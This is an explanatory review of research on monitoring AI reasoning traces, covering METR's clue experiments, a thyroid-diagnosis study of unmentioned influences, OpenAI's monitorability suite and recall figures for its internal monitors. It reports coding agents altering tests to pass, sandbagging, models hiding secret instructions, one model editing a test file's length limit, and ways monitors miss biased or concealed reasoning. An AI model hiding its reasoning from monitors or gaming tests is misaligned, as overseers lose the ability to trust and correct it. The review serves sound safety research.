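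METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake record of a code change, in which the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To measure how much a clue depended on a reasoning trace, METR asked the model to solve it without one and estimated the probability that the model gave to the right answer. METR counted a clue as requiring a trace if this probability was 1% or less. Three clues copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial by this measure, because every model gave the right answer a probability of at least 99% without a trace.

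The models often failed to acknowledge that they were using a clue, even a hard one, but they nearly always wrote out the steps needed to solve it. If the clue was "7 + 8 * 2", a model might claim in its trace that it had seen the multiplication in a dream, then do the arithmetic correctly. METR counted such traces as informative, although the stated source was false. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace to solve, it found three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors.

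METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the trace and the final output, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. At these rates, a clean result cuts the odds of clue use by a factor of about 137, so an initial 10% chance would drop to about 0.08%. If dangerous behaviour were as easy to detect, reading traces could come close to ruling it out.

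However, the detector also caught 99% of clue use when the clue was trivial, so the need for written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The type of problem probably matters too. Solving a difficult maths problem without a clue takes a lot of visible work, so a correct answer without that work looks suspicious even if the trace never mentions a clue. A monitor can't rely on this sign when a model recommends a job candidate, because the model could argue plausibly for many different answers.

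The set-up was also artificial in ways that could have made detection easier. Without special prompting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote what it called a rather unnatural prompt to make models use them. METR worried that this prompt might also make models mention the clues more. To check, it had expert prompters spend 119 hours trying to make the traces less informative, and the results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

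### How many answers an influence must have changed

Outside these maths problems, a model often has a decent chance of giving the same answer without the influence, so experimenters can't expect every trace to mention it. They need a lower bound on how many answers the influence caused, which they can get by comparing how often the model gives that answer with and without it.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, derive this minimum as follows. Let p₁₁ be the probability that a model gives a chosen target answer when the influence is present and it writes a trace. Let p₀₁ be the probability when the influence is absent and it still writes a trace. In N runs with the influence present, the model gives the target answer about p₁₁N times. Without the influence it would have done so about p₀₁N times, from other evidence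 or by luck. If adding the influence doesn't create more of these independent successes, at least (p₁₁ − p₀₁)N of the target answers depended on it. As a share of all target answers, this is

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

with R set to zero if the difference is negative. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction, and OpenAI's suite of monitorability tests uses it too. The score for the traces is then

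M = min(1, mention rate / R)

where the mention rate is the share of target-answer traces that describe the influence as part of the reasoning.

Suppose a hint raises the rate of some answer from 30% to 60%. In 1,000 runs with the hint, the model gives that answer 600 times. About 300 of these could have occurred anyway, so the hint was responsible for at least 300, and R is 300/600, or 0.5. If 10% of the 600 traces mention the hint, then 60 mention it when at least 300 should, and M is 60/300, or 0.2.

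R can greatly understate the share of answers that were influenced. If a model relies on one laboratory value in every diagnosis but would still get half of them right without it, the true share is 100%, while R is only 50%. M can be too high as a result, and also because it counts mentions in traces that the influence didn't affect. M is therefore an upper bound on the recall of any monitor that depends on the model mentioning the influence. If M is 0.2, at least 80% of influenced answers have no such mention, so the absence of a mention lowers the odds of an influence by a factor of at most 1.25, assuming no false alarms.

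R and M describe large sets of traces and don't identify which individual answers the hint changed. Models generate words partly at random, so an answer may differ between two runs even if the hint had no effect. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because a small change in the prompt can alter an early word and thereby change the rest of the trace.

### Necessary for the answer or for the influence

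Bürger and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be necessary, but they ask what it is necessary for. A model may need to write out its reasoning to diagnose a patient, but not to take the patient's age into account. It might write several paragraphs converting laboratory values to familiar units, and age might then affect its choice in the single pass of the network that produces the answer. The table lists the researchers' four levels of necessity, each of which includes the requirements of the levels above it. The examples of cheating are theirs and hypothetical.

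| Level | What the trace is necessary for | How a coding model might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is easy, and the model simply writes the expected test results into its code |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to reason to discover that the task is too hard, but can then write in the test results without further planning |
| 2 | Processing the influence, possibly in scattered steps or as a slight bias in other reasoning | The model considers cheating implicitly while working on the task, with no step devoted to it |
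| 3.m | At least m passes of the network in a row devoted mainly to the influence | The cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it over m tokens |

On this view, the arithmetic hints in the study by Emmons and colleagues were very probably at Level 3.m, which would explain why monitoring worked so well there. Nobody had yet shown a failure above Level 0. Bürger and colleagues looked for failures at Levels 1 and 2.

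### Patient sex and the thyroid

Their main task uses patient records that an Australian institute collected in the 1980s. A model reads 22 attributes of a patient, including age, sex, medication and hormone levels, and chooses among 10 thyroid conditions. Most of the published results are for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters.

To test an attribute, the researchers deleted the sentence containing it from the prompt. They sampled 1,000 traces with the sentence and 1,000 without it, and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis. They studied only cases where the attribute raised this rate by more than 8 percentage points. They selected these cases using a separate batch of traces, because selecting and measuring on the same traces would have favoured effects that looked large by luck.

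They also made the model answer without a trace. If the probability of the correct diagnosis was then below 1%, they treated the trace as necessary for the answer. Such a trace is hard to dismiss as a rationalisation, because the model is unlikely to have reached the diagnosis before writing it.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each trace used an attribute. Repeating the attribute in an opening summary didn't count. In one example, Qwen3-8B first notes that the patient is a 61-year-old male and doesn't refer to his sex again. It reasons at length about his hormone levels and correctly diagnoses compensated hypothyroidism. A trace sampled without the patient's sex in the prompt ends in a different diagnosis, but so does one sampled without his age. This illustrates why the researchers needed thousands of traces to measure an influence.

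The patient's sex and "query on thyroxine", a field recording whether there was a question about the patient's use of that hormone, both had a clear effect that the traces almost never mentioned. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine field at least 24%, with M close to zero for both, although the trace was necessary for the answer. These percentages are averages over the patients who passed the 8-point threshold, so they don't apply to all of the model's thyroid diagnoses.

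The researchers repeated the experiment with invented patients who had one of 48 illnesses, and again found that age and sex influenced diagnoses much more often than the traces indicated. In a third task, models guessed an athlete's Olympic sport from details such as height and weight. The host city seemed to have an unmentioned influence, but the result wasn't statistically significant. Monitoring also failed in tests on three other models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. For two of the smaller models, some hints in ordinary multiple-choice questions had an unmentioned effect only when the model wrote a trace. Rationalisation may therefore not explain all of the older results either.

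### Whether the influence could have come in at the end

These results establish Level 1, because the model needed the trace to reach the diagnosis. But it may still have reasoned about the hormones in writing and added the effect of sex in a single pass at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by giving the model the missing attribute late.

The researchers started with traces that the model had written without the attribute in its prompt. They interrupted each trace at 20 points and made the model answer, to find the earliest point after which its answer no longer changed. At that point, they inserted the attribute into the prompt but left the existing trace and the network's stored activations for it unchanged. The model then had one pass in which to use the attribute. The resulting change in the probability of the correct answer is the attribute's direct effect.

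The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for patient sex and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore had to pass through the reasoning that the model needed for its diagnosis, rather than being added at the end, but the monitor still missed it. When the researchers fixed only the words of the trace and let the network recompute its activations with the attribute present, the figures rose to about 8% and 22%.

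This puts the failures at Level 2, at least for the 13 or 14 patients in each test, all of whom had the same diagnosis. The patient's sex may have changed how the model interpreted a hormone level in a single step, and later steps may have carried the effect forward. The result doesn't show that the model reasoned at length about the patient's sex while writing about something else.

The mechanism is unknown, and the experiment can't distinguish between three possible explanations. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the attribute might slightly bias many steps, or that the model might use it implicitly, for instance by applying a different normal range to men and women without saying so. The model might also reason about the attribute internally and leave it out of the text. This last possibility is the most worrying for safety, because it would mean that the model can conceal deliberate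 reasoning while it writes.

Because the test for necessity compares a full trace with no trace, it also can't distinguish a model that needs the words from one that needs only the extra passes of the network that come with writing them. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose replacing the trace with an equally long one from an unrelated task. If the answer remains just as likely, the model didn't need the content of the original trace to reach it. As a test case, they trained a model on mismatched traces of this kind. A normal-looking trace from such a model would reveal little, even if the model needed the trace to reach its answer.

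The thyroid study has other limits. It used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous behaviour, and using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is often proper medicine. The largest model had 31 billion parameters, because the experiments already took about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. M also depends on the assumption that a factor with a large enough effect is important enough to mention, but a factor that changes only close decisions could pass the threshold too.

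Finally, the method provides no true negatives (cases where an attribute certainly had no influence), so a model could get a perfect score by claiming that every attribute mattered. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models forced to report hints also reported hints that weren't there. The thyroid study checked its judge's labels by hand to guard against labels applied too readily, and found about 95% agreement. But without true negatives, it can measure only missed influences, not false alarms.

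### Casual remarks and secret instructions

The medical experiments used small models and ordinary patient details. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested seven larger or more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and compared two ways of introducing the same influence. In one version, a user choosing a flight might mention in passing that people have criticised one airline for its labour practices. In the other, the user tells the model to act on this criticism and hide having done so. The monitor, based on GPT-5, was told exactly which influence to look for.

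The table gives the share of changed answers, or of significant shifts for ratings, in which the monitor detected the influence. The last column gives the results with an added system prompt of the kind a developer might write to keep the model focused on relevant facts.

| Task | Secret instruction | Casual influence | Casual influence with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
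| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the positions of earlier answers | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In most of these tasks, the secret instruction was easier to detect than the casual influence. Models tended to discuss the instruction in their traces even though they had been told to hide it. Many safety tests of CoT monitors ask a model to carry out a hidden task, so a monitor that does well on them may do much worse when nobody has told the model to hide anything.

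In the everyday choices, Duzan and Stickland used guidance prompts that told models to base their analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. The models still changed their answers almost as often, but the monitor now caught only 5% of the changes. With recall that low, a trace that the monitor doesn't flag is almost no evidence that the influence is gone. A developer who read the traces might still conclude that the instruction had removed the bias.

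Duzan and Stickland also tested the argument from necessity. They split a fact about an airline into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so the model had to trace ownership and contracts to learn which airline the complaint was about. Necessity clearly helped. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51% for the influences they could rewrite this way, though the monitor still missed about half of the changed answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, detection rose from 6% to 76%.

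METR's detector did much better on clues that needed written reasoning. This may be because working out the clue in METR's problems gave the answer directly, so the monitor only had to establish that the model had worked it out. A model choosing a flight, by contrast, can openly work out that an airline's contractor withheld overtime pay and then justify its choice by the departure time. The trace doesn't show whether the withheld pay affected the choice.

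A chain of six links was enough to make most of the models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. A test that forces one model to write down its reasoning may not force a stronger one to, so developers would have to measure again, for each new model, whether the test requires written reasoning.

The study had only summaries of the Claude models' traces, which may omit parts of the full text. Its monitor also agreed with human labels in only 88.3% of 120 cases, but a developer relying on an automated monitor would face the same kind of errors.

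### Which dangers a clean trace helps to exclude

The evidence for monitoring is most encouraging for dangers that need long, dedicated planning, such as a model's escape from its developer's control. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3.m if m is large enough, and the results from METR and from Emmons and colleagues support this. This expectation assumes that the model's words remain readable, that the model has little control over what it writes in its trace, and that nobody has trained it against the monitor. It is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how many planning steps a current model would need to escape or commit sabotage.

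A reasoning trace that shows no sign of bias is weak evidence that the model's judgement is unbiased. A model might favour one supplier, rate certain applicants lower, or be slightly too lenient when it reviews the safety of another AI system, and it could give a sensible explanation for each decision. Some forms of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) may also leave no sign in the trace, because choosing a wrong option on a test takes little planning. Reading more traces wouldn't help much, because a monitor that missed the problem in one trace would be likely to miss it in others.

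*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that these unmentioned influences can cause some harm but do not permit complex scheming, because a model that has to keep its real aim out of the trace can't use the trace to plan for it. That seems right for a plan with many steps that depend on one another. But a constant preference that pushes thousands of separate decisions in the same direction could do a lot of damage without any plan.

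Experimenters can look for such a preference without relying on the trace by changing one detail in the prompt, running the model many times and counting the answers. Bürger and colleagues discovered the effect of patient sex this way. But the method works only if somebody suspects the right detail and that detail is in the prompt. If training has given a model a hidden objective, experimenters can't remove it by editing the prompt.

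## OpenAI's measurements: cheating coding agents and a test suite for monitorability

Some misbehaviour leaves evidence in a model's output, so researchers can confirm it without knowing what caused it. Cheating on programming tasks is the usual example. In training, a coding model can read and edit files, and it earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests. It can earn the same reward by altering the tests or the grading script. *hacktrace* (2026) notes that a pass is therefore not enough to show that the model did the task. But the altered files remain, and researchers who find them can use these confirmed cases of cheating to measure a monitor's recall.

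Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of cheating in a March 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had a second language model read the traces of coding agents in training and look for cheating. The traces can help distinguish honest edits from dishonest ones. For example, a model may delete a test because the test is broken or because it has given up on the problem, and its reasoning may reveal which. Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against the monitor made its traces less informative.

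OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading reasoning traces for misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company already uses chain-of-thought monitors to look for cheating in its frontier models and in the agents its staff use. But a monitor that catches agents altering tests may still be poor at spotting flattery or biased advice, and a change in training could make traces less useful without anybody noticing.

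### Three kinds of test

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a suite of 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments, to measure monitorability more broadly. The paper describing it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In each test, the experimenters know some fact about the model's behaviour, and a monitor tries to infer it from the model's chain of thought, from its actions and final output, or from all three.

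Intervention tests are a more careful version of the planted-hint tests described earlier. In one of the health tests, the prompt includes the patient's own guess at the diagnosis, and the monitor has to detect whether that guess influenced the answer.

Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list these ways in advance. If the model gets the answer right, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.

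In outcome-property tests, experimenters can check the output for the property of interest. One such test gives the model a coding task with a limit on length or running time that should be impossible to meet without cheating. If the program passes anyway, the model has presumably cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating in the reasoning.

OpenAI also groups the tests by subject. Some look for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), some for bias, and some for other misbehaviour such as lying. A "neutral" group covers ordinary reasoning in which the model does nothing wrong. The neutral tests remain usable if models learn to behave well during testing, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well these tests predict failures in real use.

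### The score

The suite's main score, g-mean², is the measure mentioned earlier that multiplies recall (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of harmless cases left unflagged (the true negative rate, TNR):

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, √(TPR × TNR), whose square is this product.

Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 200 coding runs, and a monitor flags 34 of these and 16 of the 160 honest runs. Its TPR is 34/40, or 0.85, its TNR is 144/160, or 0.90, and its g-mean², the product of the two, is 0.765. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 but a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that ignores the trace and flags a random fraction q of the runs scores q(1 − q), so a monitor can score 0.25 by flagging half the runs at random.

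In this example, a clean result cuts the odds of cheating by a factor of 0.90/0.15, or 6. The score alone doesn't determine that factor, but it sets a minimum. Neither rate can exceed 1, so recall is at least as high as the score. For a score g of 0.5 or more, the factor is smallest when recall equals g and there are no false alarms, which makes it 1/(1 − g). A score of 0.765 therefore guarantees a factor of about 4, while 0.9 guarantees 10 and 0.99 guarantees 100. These minimums apply to each test separately, and a high average over 24 environments can include a very low score in one of them.

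They also don't carry over to intervention tests, where nobody knows which individual answers the hint changed. The suite applies the correction described for the thyroid study, dividing the monitor's flag rate by the minimum share of answers that the hint must have influenced. This is generous, because the monitor gets full credit for flagging enough runs, even if they are the wrong ones. If a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 30% to 31%, only one in 31 of those answers has to be due to the hint, so flagging one in 31 is enough for perfect recall. Process tests have no harmless cases that a monitor could wrongly flag, so *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which used six of the suite's tests on 12 models, reports only recall for them.

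Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure monitorability differently in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They have a language model grade traces for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Because this method uses no confirmed bad cases, it is easy to apply to a new model but can't measure how many bad cases a monitor misses. They present it as a complement to testing with models that try to evade the monitor.

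*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is more convenient for ruling a behaviour out. It sets each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of honest runs and measures how many of 1,286 known coding hacks the monitor catches. With recall r, a clean result divides the odds of a hack by 0.98/(1 − r). But the threshold is an estimate, and on one of the two benchmarks it is based on only 187 honest runs, about four of which are flagged.

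### What OpenAI found

OpenAI found that most of the frontier reasoning models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Besides its own models, it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, whose full traces it could access. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, a sycophancy test.

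A model can usually run at several levels of reasoning effort, and monitorability scores rose as it reasoned for longer. Longer traces may include more of the steps that led to the answer. They may also give the monitor more chances to find something incriminating.

Less encouragingly, larger models were harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability. OpenAI trained a family of models using a hundredfold range of compute for pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. A small model could do about as well as a large one by reasoning at greater length. The larger network does more computation for each token, so it can leave more of its reasoning out of the text. A developer could deploy the smaller model to make monitoring easier, but would pay more for computing and perhaps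 get slightly worse performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning might make traces harder to monitor even if nobody grades them, for example by rewarding short reasoning. OpenAI followed two of its largest training runs and found no substantial decline in monitorability, which rose in the early steps and then changed little. That is a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a different result from much longer training. The outcome may also depend on what the training rewards. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with a faulty reward cheated in at least 59% of coding runs, and the highest g-mean² was 0.34, not far above what random flagging can achieve. Replacing a weak monitor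 with a much stronger one raised the scores by only about 0.1 on average.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when they were stronger or spent more effort on the task, and the extra effort helped more when they could see the reasoning. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to supervise a strong model with a weaker but trusted one. OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model wrote a new reasoning trace before replying, and giving the monitor this second trace improved detection, especially when the first had been short. The replies alone helped less, so the reasoning contained more evidence of misbehaviour than the replies did. The experiments covered only a few questions, and OpenAI calls them preliminary.

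*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a separate, fully open benchmark with 1,514 test cases in 19 tasks. Its results agree with the earlier evidence that monitoring works better when the model has to reason about the decisive factor to produce its response. But more capable models tended to be less monitorable, and closed models did worse than open ones. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, which come from varying one thing at a time in related models. A new model may be larger and also reason for longer, and these changes can have opposite effects on monitorability. In stress tests designed to lower monitorability, it fell by up to 30% on some tasks that needed no structured reasoning about the decisive factor.

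Scores from the two benchmarks are not interchangeable. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which follows MonitorBench, scores its intervention tests by the corrected recall alone, so a monitor that flagged every trace would receive the maximum score.

### Telling an influence from luck

An intervention test is meaningful only if the intervention had an effect. In OpenAI's set-up, the model answers each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. The original analysis kept every question on which the target answer was more frequent with the intervention. Even if a hint does nothing, the target answer will be more frequent with it about half the time by chance. The monitor's score then drops because it failed to find an influence that doesn't exist.

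An obvious remedy is to keep only the questions with a large effect but, as in the thyroid study, selecting and scoring on the same runs would favour lucky results. With their April 2026 release of the tests, Guan and colleagues introduced a stricter filter that separates the two steps. It randomly assigns 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to selection and the other 12 to scoring. A question qualifies if the difference between the two conditions in the first group is more than 1.96 times its standard error,

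√( p₁(1 − p₁)/18 + p₀(1 − p₀)/18 )

where p₁ and p₀ are the frequencies of the target answer with and without the intervention. Suppose the model gives this answer in 6 of 18 runs without a hint and 12 of 18 with it. The difference is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.31, so the question just qualifies. If the hint had raised the count only to 9, the difference would be 0.17 against a threshold of 0.32, and the filter would drop the question.

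The new filter changed one worrying result. During a long reinforcement learning run, the monitorability score on a sandbagging test had appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to hide deliberate underperformance. Guan and colleagues inspected the runs and found that many of the wrong answers seemed to be ordinary mistakes, often different from the wrong answer the prompt had suggested. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score. This removes the evidence of a decline but doesn't show that monitorability held up, because the later model sandbagged too rarely to test it.

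The filter can also leave very few questions. Outside researchers ran the hint tests on three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On average, 19–24% of questions from the maths competition AIME qualified, or about 20 of the 90, along with 16–17% from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 3–5% from the maths dataset MATH. All of the MATH results fell below the 10% minimum. Different questions also qualify for different models, so two models' scores may come from effectively different tests. A stronger hint would let more questions through, but the strength of a hint may vary between models.

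The filter also excludes small influences by design. The thyroid study had 1,000 traces per condition, so it could count effects of little more than 8 percentage points. With the suite's 18 runs per condition, an effect that small would rarely pass the filter. The suite therefore provides little evidence about the slight, persistent biases that were hardest to see in the medical traces. Making the filter more sensitive would take many more runs per question, because lowering the threshold alone would readmit the noise.

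### When the answer key is wrong

Outcome-property tests avoid most of these problems because they concern what the model did, but somebody still has to decide which runs were bad. For the impossible coding tasks, the suite sets the limit by dividing a reference program's length or running time by some factor. This fails if the reference program is much longer than necessary. In one problem, the reference program had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a correct program with 93. The suite would count this as cheating and penalise a monitor that correctly let it pass.

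The same model also took an extreme length limit for a mistake. The limit was 20 characters, but the reference program had 456, so the model raised the limit to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a program that worked. It should have asked first, but the task gave it no way to do so. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is cheating. On the length-limit tasks, the monitor's g-mean (the square root of the suite's score) was about 17 percentage points higher under the strictest definition of cheating than under the loosest. Some of what looks like poor monitoring may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as cheating.

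OpenAI has found similar faults. GPT-5.4 scored lower overall than GPT-5, partly because of false alarms, which OpenAI examined. In a health test and a test of whether stored memories bias the model's advice, the monitor had correctly noticed that the model was using the hint, but the grading counted this as an error because the final answer hadn't changed in the expected way. OpenAI has since stopped using the memory test and another on scheming until it has better versions. A later drop, on the test with the patient's own diagnosis, seems to have been real. GPT-5.5 discussed the patient's guess cautiously and didn't cite it as evidence, yet became more likely to choose it. The monitor had no good reason to flag these traces, much as in the thyroid study.

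Only the outcome-property tests bear directly on misbehaviour. A monitor's success on an intervention test shows that the model mentions what affects its answers, and success on a process test shows that the model writes out its steps. Neither measures how often a monitor would miss sabotage, so a developer can't use a good process score to estimate the odds that a model is not sabotaging its work. These tests are still useful for tracking whether a new training method has made traces less informative in general, which was one of OpenAI's aims.

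The direct tests can also include very few bad cases. OpenAI reports a result outside the intervention group if there are at least three positive instances. If there are only three and the monitor catches them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is still 63%, the same as for the three model organisms in Anthropic's safety-case sketch.

### Mistakes that models make by themselves

Errors in technical reasoning are much easier to collect than confirmed cases of misbehaviour. They aren't malicious, but a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step resembles a cheating program because the output looks fine even though the process is bad. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists annotated most of the 237 solutions, two language models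 debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. This review found errors in 107 solutions. Eight monitors then had to find the flawed solutions without seeing the correct answers.

The table gives the results. The last two columns apply the formulas above to the published rates.

| Monitor | Recall | Sound solutions left unflagged | g-mean² | Odds of an error after a clean result fall by a factor of |
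|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.63 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 54% | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 38% | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34% | 74% | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.08 | 2.8 |

About 45% of the solutions contained an error, and so did about 19% of those that Fable 5 passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best recall because it flagged almost everything. It passed only about 13 of the 237 solutions, too few to reliably estimate the error rate among them.

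Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the correct answer, and average recall rose from 62% to 84%. Nearly all of the improvement came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the monitor could infer an error without checking the argument. On the 24 solutions that contained an error but still reached the right answer, average recall fell from about 52% to 44%, a change small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, they told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. Fable 5 flagged 19% of these solutions, down from 83% when it was given no answer. In more than half of the cases where a monitor had previously identified the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution.

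Researchers who give a monitor the reference answer may therefore overestimate its ability to check reasoning. OpenAI had a related problem in the health tests for GPT-5.5. The monitor's instructions included the correct diagnosis, and the monitor tended to mistake a diagnosis the model had only considered for the model's final answer. Telling the monitor to first work out the model's final answer helped only a little.

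The physics results may not transfer to sabotage. Of the 24 solutions with a hidden error, only two had a fault in the argument that supported the answer. In the others, the model corrected the error later, the error was in a side remark, or the answer didn't depend on it. A missing step in a plot to damage a codebase might be easier or harder to notice. But the best monitors still missed about a quarter of these errors, which were ordinary mistakes that no model was trying to hide.

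*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks chosen because the reasoning trace leaves out or misrepresents what drives the behaviour. Human reviewers and language-model monitors with optimised instructions both often did no better than chance on them. The researchers selected the tasks for difficulty, so the results don't measure how common such cases are, but they do show that hiring careful readers would not fix the problem.

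### Stating what a monitoring result supports

Li and colleagues want researchers to report evidence of faithfulness and evidence of monitorability separately, because neither property established the other in their two experiments. Guan and colleagues agree that the properties differ, but think developers should care about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring. In their example, a model multiplies two long numbers and doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Their view is reasonable for a monitor used as an alarm. But if someone cites a clean trace as evidence that the model had no bad reasons, it matters a great deal whether the trace includes the model's reasons.

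Li and colleagues propose that every claim about CoT oversight come with a short "licensing statement". The statement lists the property claimed and the text the monitor saw, such as the raw trace or a summary. It also marks each link from the model's computation to the trace, the output and the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or assumed. The conclusion can't be drawn if any link is unsupported, and it is conditional on any link that is assumed.

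Their example is a university that audits a tutoring assistant for excessive deference to authority. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, so the university is allowed to use it to flag swayed answers in similar cases. The university is not allowed to show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because no test has established that the trace is such an account. Even flagging needs caution, because only 11 of the 22 answers had been swayed, and catching all 11 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%.

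By the same reasoning, a claim that a behaviour is absent also requires that the recall measured on labelled cases hold for unlabelled ones, which researchers usually have to assume. Li and colleagues add that as monitors overtake human experts, agreement with human labels will no longer be enough to validate them, and researchers will need other evidence, such as running a reported exploit to see if it works. Coding tasks are well suited to this, although the faulty length limits show that an automated test may still have the wrong answer key.

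### How much a clean result should reassure

The most useful recall figures come from monitors that OpenAI uses on its own models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested the monitor for its internal coding agents on two sabotage benchmarks, where recall was 100% and 99.1%. It also tested the monitor on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severe misbehaviour (level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4). The monitor classified each transcript ten times and rated it at least level 3 in 97.6% of attempts. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%.

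OpenAI removed the relevant category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and ran it again to estimate how it would handle a new kind. Fewer than half of the cases previously rated as severe still got that rating. An earlier monitor for deceptive reasoning had 84% recall, according to the American think tank AEI's summary of the GPT-5 system card.

The table assumes no false alarms, which is the most favourable case, and a 10% chance before screening that the transcript contains the behaviour.

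| What the monitor had to catch | Recall | Odds fall by a factor of at most | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in the BashArena benchmark | 99.1% | 111 | 0.10% |
| Severe misbehaviour in 21 real transcripts | 97.6% | 42 | 0.27% |
| Deceptive reasoning, earlier monitor | 84% | 6.3 | 1.7% |
| Borderline severe misbehaviour | 69% | 3.2 | 3.3% |
| Severe misbehaviour of a kind missing from the instructions | under 50% | 2 | over 5.3% |

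The second row is less certain than it looks, because the ten classifications of each transcript are not independent. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 transcripts every time, the true miss rate could still be about 13%, and a clean result would then cut the odds by a factor of less than 8. The result also depends on how staff found the 21 transcripts. If they used an earlier monitor, the sample leaves out whatever that monitor missed.

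For a company that monitors a large volume of work, the number of missed cases may matter more than the odds for any one transcript. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo steps from past coding sessions, the monitor rated 0.01% of them as severe. If that is the true rate, about 100 in a million such steps would be severe, and a monitor with 97.6% recall would miss two or three of them. If all 100 belonged to a category that the monitor's instructions didn't mention, it would miss more than 50.

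The monitor still rated 95% of those missed cases at level 2 or above. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, but the company says it is developing further stages to find unusual cases at the lower levels. If these stages worked perfectly, a clean result could cut the odds of an unfamiliar kind of severe misbehaviour by a factor of up to 20 instead of 2. However, the stages would have to find those cases among a much larger number of minor ones.

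## Reasoning traces as evidence in METR's model evaluations and after the Hugging Face attack

A monitor that does well on labelled transcripts is useful only if it is also run on the transcripts in which harm occurs and somebody acts on its warnings. Outside benchmarks, nobody knows beforehand how a transcript should be labelled, and evaluators often depend on the developer for the reasoning traces and the facts needed to interpret them.

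### GPT-5 and deliberate underperformance

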